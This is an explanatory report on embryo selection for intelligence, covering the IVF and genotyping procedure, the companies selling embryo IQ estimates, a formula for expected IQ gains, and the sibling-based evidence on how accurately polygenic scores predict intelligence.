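# Embryo selection for intelligence: expected gains, risks, and timing relative to advanced AI

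## What is embryo selection for intelligence?

In embryo selection for intelligence, prospective parents create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), buy DNA-based estimates of how the child from each embryo would score on intelligence tests, and have the embryo with the highest estimate transferred to the womb. The procedure does not alter the embryos' DNA. American companies have sold these estimates openly since 2025, and embryo selection is the only genetic method of raising intelligence now in use.

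Embryo selection for intelligence combines two older techniques. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts that clinics have tested IVF embryos for decades for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down syndrome and for single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis. Separately, geneticists learned to predict traits in adults by adding up many small genetic differences. Embryo selection makes the same kind of prediction using cells from IVF embryos.

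### The procedure

In a monthly cycle, the ovaries usually mature one egg. For IVF, a woman injects hormones, typically for ten days to two weeks, so that many eggs mature together. A doctor then retrieves the eggs in a minor operation, passing a needle through the vaginal wall, guided by ultrasound. In the laboratory, an embryologist either mixes the eggs with sperm or injects a single sperm into each one.

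The fertilised eggs grow in culture for five or six days, and many stop developing during that time. Those that survive become blastocysts, which are hollow balls of a hundred or more cells. An inner clump of cells can form the fetus, and an outer layer can form the placenta. A couple may get as many as ten embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten, though many get far fewer.

The embryologist then biopsies the embryo by taking a few cells from the outer layer, leaving the inner cells alone, and usually freezes the embryo while a laboratory tests the sample. Orchid, a Californian testing company, asks for about five cells per embryo, the same number as standard embryo tests. Five cells contain very little DNA, so the laboratory makes millions of copies of it before genotyping the embryo, which means identifying its genetic variants.

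Companies get an embryo's genetic data in different ways. Orchid reads over 99 per cent of the embryo's DNA, while Genomic Prediction tests only selected variants. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a third approach, in which the company sequences both parents' full genomes and combines them with sparse data from the chromosome test that many clinics already run on embryos. This can work because nearly every stretch of an embryo's DNA is copied from one of its parents. The sparse data are enough to identify which stretch the embryo inherited, and the parent's sequence shows which variants it contains.

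Software then predicts each embryo's IQ from its genetic variants, and the parents receive a report with this prediction and estimates of disease risk. They rank the embryos, giving IQ and disease risk whatever weight they prefer. The clinic thaws the first choice and places it in the womb through a thin tube. If no pregnancy follows, the parents try the next embryo in their ranking.

### IQ, g and heritability

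IQ is scored on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The score describes a person's rank among people of the same age and, unlike height, isn't an absolute quantity.

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number series and shape puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called general cognitive ability, or g. Any single test measures g with error, because people sometimes sleep badly or guess well. This error matters here because large genetic databases mostly hold short tests. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the New York company Nucleus Genomics bases its "IQ" estimates on the verbal-numerical reasoning test of the UK Biobank, a British research database.

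Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. It describes a group and can't be applied to one person, so Nucleus's New York subway banners declaring that "IQ is 50% genetic" could be misread as saying that genes supply half of each person's IQ. Heritability also depends on the group's environment. If a country gave all its children identical homes and schools, heritability would rise even though no genes had changed. The heritability of IQ also changes with age. Kazinform's *From health to IQ*, a news report rather than a scientific source, gives a common summary of the research, about 20 per cent in infancy and 80 per cent in adulthood, though the adult figure is at the high end of published estimates.

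Selection can work only if the heritability of intelligence is well above zero and someone knows which genetic variants affect it and whether each one raises or lowers it.

### How a polygenic score is built

That knowledge comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), in which researchers collect DNA and test results from a very large number of people. The data behind Nucleus's intelligence score came from about 500,000 people, according to Freedom Bunker. At each of several million places where people's DNA commonly differs, researchers count how many copies of one variant each person carries (0, 1 or 2) and calculate how much the average test score changes with each extra copy. For nearly every variant, the change is a tiny fraction of an IQ point.

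A polygenic score adds these effects up. If *x* is the number of copies that an embryo carries of a variant and *w* is the weight of that variant, then

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₘxₘ*

where *m* can be very large. Nucleus's intelligence model draws on about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Statisticians also adjust the raw weights, because neighbouring variants tend to travel together and a plain sum would count the same effect several times.

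Here is an invented case with four variants, in which the weights are in IQ points per copy and far larger than real ones:

| Variant | Weight | Mother's copies | Father's copies | Embryo A | Embryo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The parents would transfer embryo A, which has a score 0.9 points above that of embryo B.

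The weights in a polygenic score reflect associations between genetic variants and intelligence, which can have environmental causes. Astral Codex Ten notes that some early studies picked up variants that were simply more common in well-off ethnic groups or in families with social advantages. A score with such weights can still predict differences between strangers because it partly tracks their circumstances, but it does much worse between two embryos of the same couple, who would grow up in the same home. Embryo selection therefore depends on how accurately a score predicts differences between full siblings, which is still disputed.

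### Why siblings differ, and what selection cannot do

Everyone carries two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When the body makes an egg or a sperm, the two copies swap segments, and each egg or sperm receives a different mix at random. Full siblings inherit the same segment from a given parent at only about half of all places in the genome, which is why they can differ a good deal in height, looks and test scores.

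The scores of a couple's embryos vary around the average of the two parents' scores. In the table that average is 0.25, with embryo A above it and embryo B below. Embryo A scores higher than both parents because it happened to receive the better version at every place where a parent had two different versions.

It is also the best embryo this couple could make. Variant 4 would add half a point per copy, but neither parent carries it, and selection can't add new variants, however many embryos the couple makes. New mutations do arise in every embryo, but selection doesn't cause useful ones. Good variants that a parent carries in double copy give the couple nothing to select for, because every embryo inherits them. The couple can select only at places in the genome where at least one of them carries two different versions.

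Selection also can't guarantee a result for any one child, although it raises the average. The score captures only part of the genetic differences between siblings, and upbringing, illness and chance also affect intelligence. The top-ranked embryo may well become a child who scores lower on intelligence tests than its frozen sibling would have.

### From a question to a product

Academics were discussing embryo selection for intelligence before anyone could sell it. In October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a preprint by Carl Shulman, a former fellow there, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013). *Global Policy* published the paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement: Curiosity or Game-changer?*, the following year (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Their interest was as much economic as medical, because they regarded human ability as a major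 input to scientific progress.

They concluded that embryo selection on its own might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They added that large effects could build up over several generations, and that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could amplify the method enough to allow very large changes. Some later estimates of the gain have been higher and others lower, but the overall conclusion has held up.

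The first commercial services screened embryos for disease risk. Genomic Prediction reported a first clinical case, for type 1 diabetes, in 2019 (Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues, 2025, *Foretelling the Future*). In 2021 the company announced the birth of the first child born after polygenic screening, a girl named Aurea. WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo* features Aurea and her father, a neurologist. Orchid entered the market in 2023.

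Both companies declined to offer height, IQ or eye colour, although Astral Codex Ten calls these trivial extensions of what they already did. Smolarczyk and colleagues list height and IQ among the traits that disease-screening firms of that period offered. That looks like a mistake, at least for Orchid, whose own list of genetic risk scores covers diseases and medical conditions but not IQ.

The restraint ended in mid-2025. Nucleus, which had until then sold genetic tests to adults, announced a product called Nucleus Embryo; TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) covers an interview with its founder, Kian Sadeghi, on 4 June. Genomic Prediction would test the embryos and report on health only, and the customer could forward the raw data to Nucleus for an IQ estimate. Herasight came into the open the following month with an IQ predictor of its own and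 a public attack on the quality of Nucleus's predictions. (Astral Codex Ten, the source for much of this history, declares conflicts of interest.)

By late 2026 the four best-known companies had divided the market as follows.

| Company | IQ estimate for embryos | Other estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genomic Prediction | No | Disease risks |
| Orchid | No | Disease risks, including single-gene disorders |
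| Herasight | Yes, in its full product | Disease risks, height, body mass index, longevity |
| Nucleus | Yes | Disease risks, height, body mass index, eye and hair colour, baldness, acne, left-handedness |

Most of this comes from NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The Genomic Prediction entry, and the detail that Herasight leaves IQ out of a cheaper "health only" version, come from the reader discussion under *The practical guide to superbabies*, a 2026 guide for prospective parents. Herasight has since added a test called NeuroRisk. Unlike a polygenic score, it counts rare damaging mutations in genes that the developing brain needs. According to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе*, it targets autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability.

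Nucleus has made the strongest advertising claims. In September 2026, Sadeghi announced a new set of models called Vitruvian and wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." A week earlier, the American advertising industry's watchdog had recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

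The number of customers is still small. In May 2026, NPR reported that, by the companies' own count, they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born. These figures cover every kind of screening, and many of the parents were mainly concerned about disease. Children selected using the IQ estimates on sale since mid-2025 are infants at most, so nobody can yet compare their adult test results with the predictions, and the case for the method rests on studies of people who are already adults.

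### A small gain now, larger gains later

The gain depends mainly on the number of embryos to choose from and how accurately the score predicts differences in intelligence between them. With five to ten embryos, published estimates of the average gain range from about 2.5 IQ points (a 2019 study in *Cell*) to about 7 (Nucleus's own white paper). Freedom Bunker reports both figures.

Other methods would loosen these limits. In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, could give a couple hundreds of embryos. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would pick the best embryos, derive eggs and sperm from them, combine these into new embryos and select again. This would fit several generations into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, could introduce variants that neither parent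 has.

*Iterated embryo selection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the theoretical gain from repeated selection at several standard deviations, which for IQ would mean 30 points or more. It identifies the main technical obstacle as the difficulty of deriving working eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. It cites a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm, which would be only a first step towards repeated selection. Couples can buy a gain of a few IQ points on average today, but gains large enough to produce people far outside the ordinary range depend on methods that do not yet work.

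## How is the expected gain in IQ calculated?

The expected gain is the average difference in IQ between the embryo with the highest score and an embryo picked at random from the same batch. One formula reproduces most published estimates, at least roughly:

expected gain = 15 × *r* × (1/√2) × *k*(*n*)

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. It converts the result into IQ points.
- *r* is the within-family accuracy of the polygenic score. If the scores of two siblings differ by one standard deviation, measured across the whole population, their IQs differ on average by 15 × *r* points.
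- 1/√2, about 0.71, allows for the fact that siblings' scores vary less than strangers' scores.
- *k*(*n*) is the height of the best of *n* embryos above the average embryo, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) derived the formula in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* and checked it against simulated embryos and real families. The 2.5-point estimate at the low end of the published range also comes from their paper.

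### Where the formula comes from

Two embryos from the same couple inherit the same DNA segment from a given parent about half the time. Their scores therefore have a correlation of 0.5 if the parents are no more alike genetically than two people paired at random.

With a correlation of 0.5 between siblings' scores, each embryo's score is the sum of two independent parts, each with half the variance that the score has in the population. One part, *z*, reflects the average of the parents and is the same for all the couple's embryos. The other part, *y*, reflects which gene versions that embryo received. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so the standard deviation of *y* is 1/√2 of the population's.

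The parents' average raises or lowers every embryo equally and so has no effect on the ranking:

max(*z* + *y*₁, …, *z* + *yₙ*) = *z* + max(*y*₁, …, *yₙ*)

Choosing the best embryo therefore means taking the highest of *n* independent draws of *y*. Because thousands of variants contribute to *y*, it is approximately normally distributed, and *k*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, two draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations and the higher one lies half that distance above the mean, so *k*(2) is 0.56.

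Suppose *r* = 0.448, a recent estimate for a commercial score after correction for error in the tests. One standard deviation of score among a couple's embryos then corresponds to 15 × 0.448 / √2 = 4.75 IQ points. The expected gain from selecting the best of five embryos is 4.75 × 1.16, or about 5.5 points, and from the best of ten it is 4.75 × 1.54, or about 7.3. Omitting the 1/√2 would wrongly give 10.3 points for ten embryos. These results, and all later ones for *r* = 0.448, are this report's own calculations from the formula, not published findings.

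The gain is measured relative to the couple's own average embryo. Highly intelligent parents start from a higher average, but in Karavani and colleagues' simulations, the gain did not depend noticeably on the parents' IQ.

### Why extra embryos add less and less

| Embryos | *k*(*n*) | Expected gain at *r* = 0.448 (IQ points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
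| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.4 |

The second embryo adds 2.7 points and the third adds 1.3. Going from five embryos to ten adds 1.8 points, and going from ten to 100 adds only 4.6.

In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains why each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. If a couple has ten embryos, the next one has roughly a one in ten chance of scoring higher than all of them. With a hundred embryos, the chance is about one in a hundred, and a new best exceeds the old one by a smaller margin.

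Mathematically, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *n*. Karavani and colleagues give the approximation

expected gain ≈ 0.77 × 15 × *r* × √(ln *n*)

and conclude from it that 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. That figure is too low. They chose the constant 0.77 to fit batches of up to 50 embryos, and it works less well outside that range. With exact values of *k*(*n*) the ratio is 3.24/1.54, or about 2.1 (own calculation). A separate simulation agrees with the higher ratio. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an article by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, estimates that selecting for education would add about ten months of schooling with ten embryos, and that another ten months would take 1,000.

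Accuracy has no such diminishing returns, since doubling *r* doubles the gain for a batch of any size. Researchers usually report *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, which must quadruple for the gain to double. Doubling *r*² still raises the gain by 41 per cent, while doubling the number of embryos from ten to twenty raises it by 21 per cent (own calculation).

Gwern calls the number of embryos the tightest constraint on the method, whereas Karavani and colleagues consider the accuracy of the polygenic score (*r*) more important. They have different time frames in mind. An ordinary IVF cycle can't supply many more embryos, so a more accurate score is the more promising improvement for today's couples. But *r* has an upper limit, while laboratory-made eggs could one day multiply the number of embryos by a hundred.

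### Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much selection could raise IQ if genetic prediction were perfect. According to Interweave Consulting's 2016 blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children*, they assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and simulated 10 million couples. The best of ten embryos came out 11.5 points above a random one. In the table below, the figure for ten embryos is theirs, and the others were calculated for this report as 7.5 × *k*(*n*).

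| Selection | Expected gain with perfect prediction (IQ points) |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points corresponds to *r*² = 0.5. If the heritability of IQ is 50 per cent, a score that captures every genetic difference between embryos has this accuracy. No score can do better, because the remaining differences between people aren't genetic. The table therefore shows upper limits on the expected gain, which selection could reach only if researchers had identified all the relevant variants and measured their effects exactly. Interweave Consulting noted in 2016 that researchers had not yet found these variants.

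The maximum gain also rises with heritability. If genes accounted for 80 per cent of the variance, as some studies of adults suggest, selecting from ten embryos with perfect prediction would yield 14.6 points (own calculation). Interweave Consulting therefore describes 7.5 points as a conservative choice from a plausible range of 7 to 11.

### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of the gain from selecting among ten embryos range from about 3 to 11.5 IQ points, mostly because they use different values of *r*. The third column below shows this report's calculation from the formula, and the last column shows each source's own estimate.

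| Source | *r*² | Formula, best of ten | Published estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.043 | 3.4 | about 3 |
| The Infinitesimal | 0.14 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Gwern | 0.33 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.50 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Gusev, a critic of embryo selection, and Herasight, which sells it, differ by only about a point in their estimates for ten embryos. Herasight's estimate is 7.3 points, based on the *r* of 0.448 used above, which is its own estimate for its own score. Gusev's is 6 points. He simulated 100,000 families and took *r*² = 0.14 as the most that a score of the usual kind could achieve within families. The scores available when he wrote explained only about 4.9 per cent of the variance, which gives a gain of 3.6 points by the formula. Herasight's *r* corresponds to an *r*² of 0.20, which is above Gusev's maximum, but it includes a correction for test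 error that Gusev did not apply.

The values of *r*² in the table also don't all measure the same thing. Karavani and colleagues measured theirs in 919 unrelated Greek conscripts. If a score predicts less well between siblings than between strangers, their estimate of 3 points is too high for that score. Gwern's 0.33 is an estimate of how much of the variance common genetic variants could explain in total. With the best score available in 2016, he expected a gain of only about 3 points.

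### Best against average and best against worst

A company can double the number it reports for the same result by comparing the best embryo with the worst instead of with the average. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the worst of ten embryos is expected to be as far below the average as the best is above it. If the best embryo has a predicted advantage of 7 points over the average, the expected gap between best and worst is 14 points. Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points would likewise become 23.

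Parents would gain the full 14 points only if they would otherwise have transferred the worst embryo. Without an IQ estimate, the clinic would pick an embryo on other grounds, such as its appearance under the microscope. If appearance is unrelated to intelligence, this amounts to a random draw, so the chosen embryo's expected IQ is the batch average. The expected gain from the test is therefore the difference between the top embryo and that average.

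Thresholds can also make a small gain look large. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with IQ in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. About a third of people with an IQ below 70 score between 67.5 and 70. If selection raised the IQ of every child in this group by 2.5 points, a third of them would cross the threshold, which could be reported as a 33.5 per cent reduction in the risk of cognitive impairment. Gusev objects to counting this way when a trait is continuous, because a child who moves from just below a cut-off to just above it has hardly changed. Another problem with the IQ example is that polygenic scores, as Karavani and colleagues point out, predict the low end of a trait less well than the rest and miss the very rare mutations behind some intellectual disability.

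### The spread of outcomes for one child

The formula gives an average over many families. One can see what it means for one child by comparing the best of ten embryos, at *r* = 0.448, with a sibling whom the same parents conceived separately, without selection.

The IQs of full siblings correlate at about 0.5, so the difference between two siblings has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)), which is 15 points. Selection shifts the average difference from zero to 7.3 points, or 0.49 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the selected child would score higher than an unselected sibling about 69 per cent of the time (own calculation), compared with 50 per cent without selection.

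If the parents' children would average 100 without selection, the selected child averages 107 but still has about a three in ten chance of scoring below 100 (own calculation). A much more predictive polygenic score would lower that chance only slightly. Karavani and colleagues considered a hypothetical score that explains 30 per cent of the variance in IQ, about seven times as much as the one they tested. The best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 109, with a 95 per cent range of 84 to 134, compared with 70 to 130 for an unselected child. The chance of an IQ below 100 would be about 26 per cent.

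They also tested the theory on height in 28 large families with an average of 9.6 adult children, treating each set of siblings as a batch of embryos. Their score explained about a quarter of the variance in height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the siblings' average. Yet the average gain across families was close to the theoretical prediction. This is good evidence that the formula works for an additive trait with a known *r*, but the height results can't be used to estimate *r* for intelligence.

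Gusev compares his figure of a 6-point gain with the 8-point average difference between two IQ tests that the same person takes 30 days apart. The comparison helps parents see how hard the gain would be to notice in one child. The gain could still be real, because testing errors cancel out over many tests and children, while a difference in average ability remains.

### What the formula leaves out

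The calculation assumes that every embryo in the batch would lead to a live birth, as Lencz and colleagues explicitly assume in their model. It also assumes that the parents choose on IQ alone. If they gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated trait, the expected gain from ten embryos would be 5.2 IQ points instead of 7.3 (own calculation), and the other trait would improve somewhat.

Assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners who resemble them, would lower the gain, because parents who carry similar variants have embryos that differ less. If spouses' scores correlate at *m*, and the population has settled into that pattern, the factor 1/√2 becomes √((1 − *m*)/2). Karavani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between the IQ scores of real spouses, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, it would reduce a gain of 7.3 points to 6.9 (own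 calculation). Gusev adds that the effect depends on why spouses resemble each other. Couples who match on intelligence itself have embryos that are more alike, but couples who match on something non-genetic, such as inherited social position, do not. Researchers still dispute which kind of matching is more common. A couple with sequenced embryos does not need to know, because the laboratory measures how much their embryos' scores differ.

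Polygenic scores also assume that genetic effects add up. But two copies of a variant may have more or less than twice the effect of one, and the effect of one variant may depend on another. Such interactions would lower the ceiling on a score's accuracy, because no weighted sum could capture all of the heritability. They would not by themselves invalidate an estimate based on siblings, because a value of *r* measured in real siblings already reflects any accuracy lost to them. With ten embryos to choose from, the selected embryo's score is on average only about 1.1 population standard deviations above its family's mean (own calculation), and plenty of living people have scores that high. Many rounds of selection could produce scores that no living person has, and the assumption of additivity would be much less secure for those scores.

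## How well do genetic scores predict intelligence within a family?

Herasight and Nucleus, the two best-known companies selling IQ estimates for embryos, both report a within-family accuracy (*r*) of about 0.44 after correcting for error in the intelligence tests. Herasight's uncorrected figure is 0.355. Choosing the best of ten embryos would add an average of 7.3 IQ points under the gain formula with Herasight's corrected figure, and 5.8 with the uncorrected one (own calculation). Each company tested its own score, and outsiders can't yet check the results in full.

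### Why scores predict better among strangers

Geneticists usually test a polygenic score on unrelated people, where differences between families add to its accuracy.

If a variant with no effect on the brain is more common in a region with better schools, a GWAS will give it a positive weight. Geneticists call this problem population structure and reduce it by adjusting for principal components (summary measures of ancestry calculated from DNA), but the adjustment can miss fine local differences. Karavani and colleagues warned that such differences can inflate a score's apparent accuracy even within a single population.

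Parents' genes also affect children through upbringing, which is called an indirect genetic effect. A mother whose variants make her a keen reader may fill the house with books, which may help her child even if the child doesn't inherit those variants. Because the child does inherit about half of them, some of the books' effect appears in a GWAS as an effect of the child's own DNA. Indirect effects can't help with selection, because all of a couple's embryos would grow up with the same mother and the same books.

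Assortative mating also distorts the estimates. If intelligent people tend to have children together, a child who gets a helpful variant from one parent is more likely than average to get other helpful variants from the other parent. The effect a GWAS estimates for each variant then includes part of the effects of the others. Most of this association disappears among one couple's embryos, because an embryo that receives one helpful variant is no more likely to receive another on a different chromosome.

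All three problems can make *r* lower among siblings than among strangers. This loss is in addition to the factor of 1/√2 in the gain formula, which accounts only for the narrower spread of siblings' scores. According to The Infinitesimal, the loss is small for most traits but often substantial for cognitive, behavioural and social traits.

### How a sibling comparison works

To remove these distortions, researchers compare full siblings. If both siblings' scores are in population standard deviations, then

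difference in IQ = 15 × *δ* × (difference in score) + other differences

where *δ* is the direct effect, the part of the score's accuracy that remains within families. Ancestry, family income and the parents' own DNA are the same for both siblings and cancel out. The siblings' scores differ only because each child received a random half of each parent's DNA, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. The direct effect *δ* is the *r* that belongs in the gain formula.

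Researchers also calculate the population effect, *β*, by ignoring who is related to whom. The ratio *δ*/*β* shows how much of the accuracy remains within families. In Herasight's largest sample, *δ* was 0.355 and *β* was 0.406. If a woman's genetic score is one standard deviation above her sister's, her expected advantage on the test is therefore 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 points over a stranger whose genetic score is equally far below hers (own calculation).

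Sibling comparisons have their own weakness because siblings influence each other. If the higher-scoring child helps the other with homework, the difference between them shrinks and *δ* comes out too low. If parents favour the brighter child at the other's expense, *δ* comes out too high. Gusev writes in The Infinitesimal that the size of these effects is almost completely unknown.

### Estimates before the commercial scores

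Karavani and colleagues based their 2019 estimate on simulated children because they had no siblings with IQ results. They paired the genomes of 919 Greek conscripts at random into 500 simulated couples and generated each couple's children by imitating how chromosomes swap segments. They then calculated the children's scores with weights from a GWAS of 234,569 people, after removing the group of studies that included the conscripts. The estimated gain averaged about 2.5 to 3 IQ points, but with ten embryos, individual couples could expect anywhere from about 1 to 7.

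Karavani and colleagues had no IQ results for their 28 large families, so they couldn't measure how much less accurately a genetic score predicts IQ differences between siblings than between unrelated people. They listed this loss of accuracy among the reasons the true gain from embryo selection might be smaller than their estimate.

Karavani and colleagues also predicted that a GWAS of about ten million people would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 7 IQ points. Herasight and Nucleus now claim gains of that size using data from far fewer people. The claim has some basis, because the same researchers had also pointed to statistical methods that could improve a score without new participants. Herasight used two of them, combining data on intelligence with data on related traits and giving more weight to variants in parts of the genome with a known function.

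Gusev estimates in The Infinitesimal that common variants explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and only 4 per cent of the variance in education, drawing on a large GWAS of siblings that Howe and colleagues published in 2022. He treats these figures as ceilings. A score from a GWAS with unlimited participants would reach them, because it would give every common variant its exact weight, but it could not exceed them.

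### Herasight's sibling results

Herasight's researchers published a validation of the company's score in 2026. They built the score mainly from the UK Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. About 182,000 people of European ancestry had taken it. The researchers tried different ways of scoring 11 Biobank tests, kept the versions with the strongest genetic signal, and added results from other GWAS. They left out data on educational attainment because it predicts less well within families.

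The researchers set aside all the Biobank's siblings so that they could test the score on people whose data had not been used to build it. They also tested the score on children aged nine and ten in ABCD, an American study of brain development.

| | UK Biobank | ABCD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sibling pairs | 4,642 | 736 |
| Measure of intelligence | One 13-question test | Common factor from ten tests |
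| Population effect (*β*) | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| Direct effect (*δ*) | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Ratio *δ*/*β* | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Reliability of the measure | 0.607 | 0.803 |
| Direct effect after correction | 0.456 | 0.408 |

In the Biobank, the score kept about 88 per cent of its accuracy within families, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 per cent (own calculation from the published standard error). The ABCD sample is too small to give a precise estimate by itself, and its result is compatible with the score keeping anywhere from about 70 per cent to all of its accuracy. The researchers pooled the two corrected effects, weighting each by its precision, and obtained 0.448. The Biobank has about five sixths of the weight in that average (own calculation).

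They then tried a second method on the Biobank data. They partly reconstructed the parents' DNA from the siblings' DNA and estimated the direct effect while holding the parents' scores constant. The ratio was 0.85, close to the first result.

The score also predicted differences between siblings beyond their test results. A sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education, a similar advantage in occupational status, and a smaller advantage of 0.10 standard deviations in family income. These results make it unlikely that the score only reflects skill at one short test.

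The Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the British population. Herasight's researchers argue that, if anything, this makes their estimate too low. A person with a low genetic score who volunteers anyway has probably had other advantages, which narrow the gap with a higher-scoring sibling. This is plausible, but the researchers don't estimate the size of the effect.

### The correction for test error

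The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its results that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is error. If *ρ* is the reliability and the errors are unrelated to DNA, then

accuracy for the test result = accuracy for true ability × √*ρ*

Dividing the measured accuracy by √*ρ* therefore gives the accuracy for true ability. For the Biobank test, this is 0.355/√0.607 = 0.456, which is 28 per cent higher.

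Gusev's ceiling and Herasight's claim seem to conflict because only Herasight's figure is corrected for the unreliability of the tests. Before the correction, Herasight's score explains 12.6 per cent of the variance in Biobank results (0.355²), which is below Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent. After it, the pooled figure is about 20 per cent (0.448²), which is above the ceiling. If the tests in Howe and colleagues' study were about as unreliable as the Biobank's, the same correction would raise the ceiling to 23 per cent (own calculation), which is above Herasight's corrected figure.

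The uncorrected 12.6 per cent is still nine tenths of the 14 per cent ceiling, which is surprisingly high because a GWAS of this size should miss a good deal of the genetic signal. Among unrelated people, the same score explains 16.4 per cent of the variance, about seven tenths of the roughly 23 per cent that common variants account for (own calculation). Either the 14 per cent is somewhat too low or Herasight's result is somewhat too high. The first explanation is easy to believe because sibling samples with cognitive tests are still small, but their size doesn't rule out the second.

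Correcting for test error makes sense because parents who choose an embryo want a more able child, and a child's luck on the day of a test has nothing to do with its DNA. The correction also suits the ordinary meaning of an IQ point, which comes from long professional tests with little error. If such a test had a reliability of 0.95, the best of ten embryos would score 7.1 points higher on it than a random one, compared with 7.3 points for true ability (own calculation). On a test as short as the Biobank's, the best embryo would score 5.8 points higher than a random one.

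A more serious objection is that the corrected figure may not show how well the genetic score predicts g. The reliability of 0.607 comes from people who took the Biobank test twice. Someone who is better at verbal and numerical puzzles than their general ability would suggest will do well both times. Correcting for test-retest error therefore gives the genetic score's accuracy for whatever the test consistently measures, including that specific skill.

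Herasight's researchers addressed the objection by estimating g from several tests together, which removes the peculiarities of any single test. They used eight measures in the Biobank and a larger set in ABCD, and the direct effect on g was 0.44 in both samples. This is the best evidence for the corrected figure because it doesn't depend on the reliability of one short test. The estimate still relies on a statistical model of how the tests relate to g, but the model fitted the data well.

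The test's exact reliability matters less. Using the 0.647 found among nearly 30,000 Biobank participants who repeated the test, instead of 0.607, would lower the corrected Biobank effect only from 0.456 to 0.441 (own calculation). In simulations, the researchers also added random error to an invented trait and showed that the correction recovered the right answer. This confirms the algebra, but it can't confirm that real test errors are unrelated to DNA, because that assumption was built into the simulations.

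The correction seems justified as long as people apply it to both sides of a comparison. Comparing Herasight's corrected 20 per cent with the uncorrected 4.3 per cent that Karavani and colleagues found in their conscripts makes the progress look nearly fivefold. Without the correction, and among unrelated people in both cases, the figure rises from 4.3 to 16.4 per cent, a little under fourfold.

### What outsiders cannot check

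All the researchers who validated Herasight's score work for the company and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study. They described only in outline how they built the score and kept the weights secret, because Herasight sells the product. All three reviewers asked for full details of the algorithm. Two later accepted the company's reasons for withholding them, but the third strongly recommended rejection. The journal published the paper with an editor's note explaining that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy without those details.

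As a partial remedy, the researchers built a second score by a standard method, using a public 2018 GWAS of intelligence from which they had again removed the Biobank siblings. They report that their main conclusions also held for this score. Other scientists can repeat that analysis to check whether a score keeps most of its accuracy within families, but they can't check the accuracy of the commercial score, which determines how much customers gain. They have to take on trust Herasight's figure of 16.4 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, which is a large advance on the 10 per cent or less that previous scores had explained.

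Evidence also conflicts on how much accuracy remains within families. Herasight's researchers acknowledge that Lin and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in another dataset. A larger loss would noticeably reduce the gain from selection. If the scores kept only 60 per cent of their accuracy instead of 88 per cent, Herasight's corrected *r* in the Biobank would be 0.31, and selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 5.1 points (own calculation).

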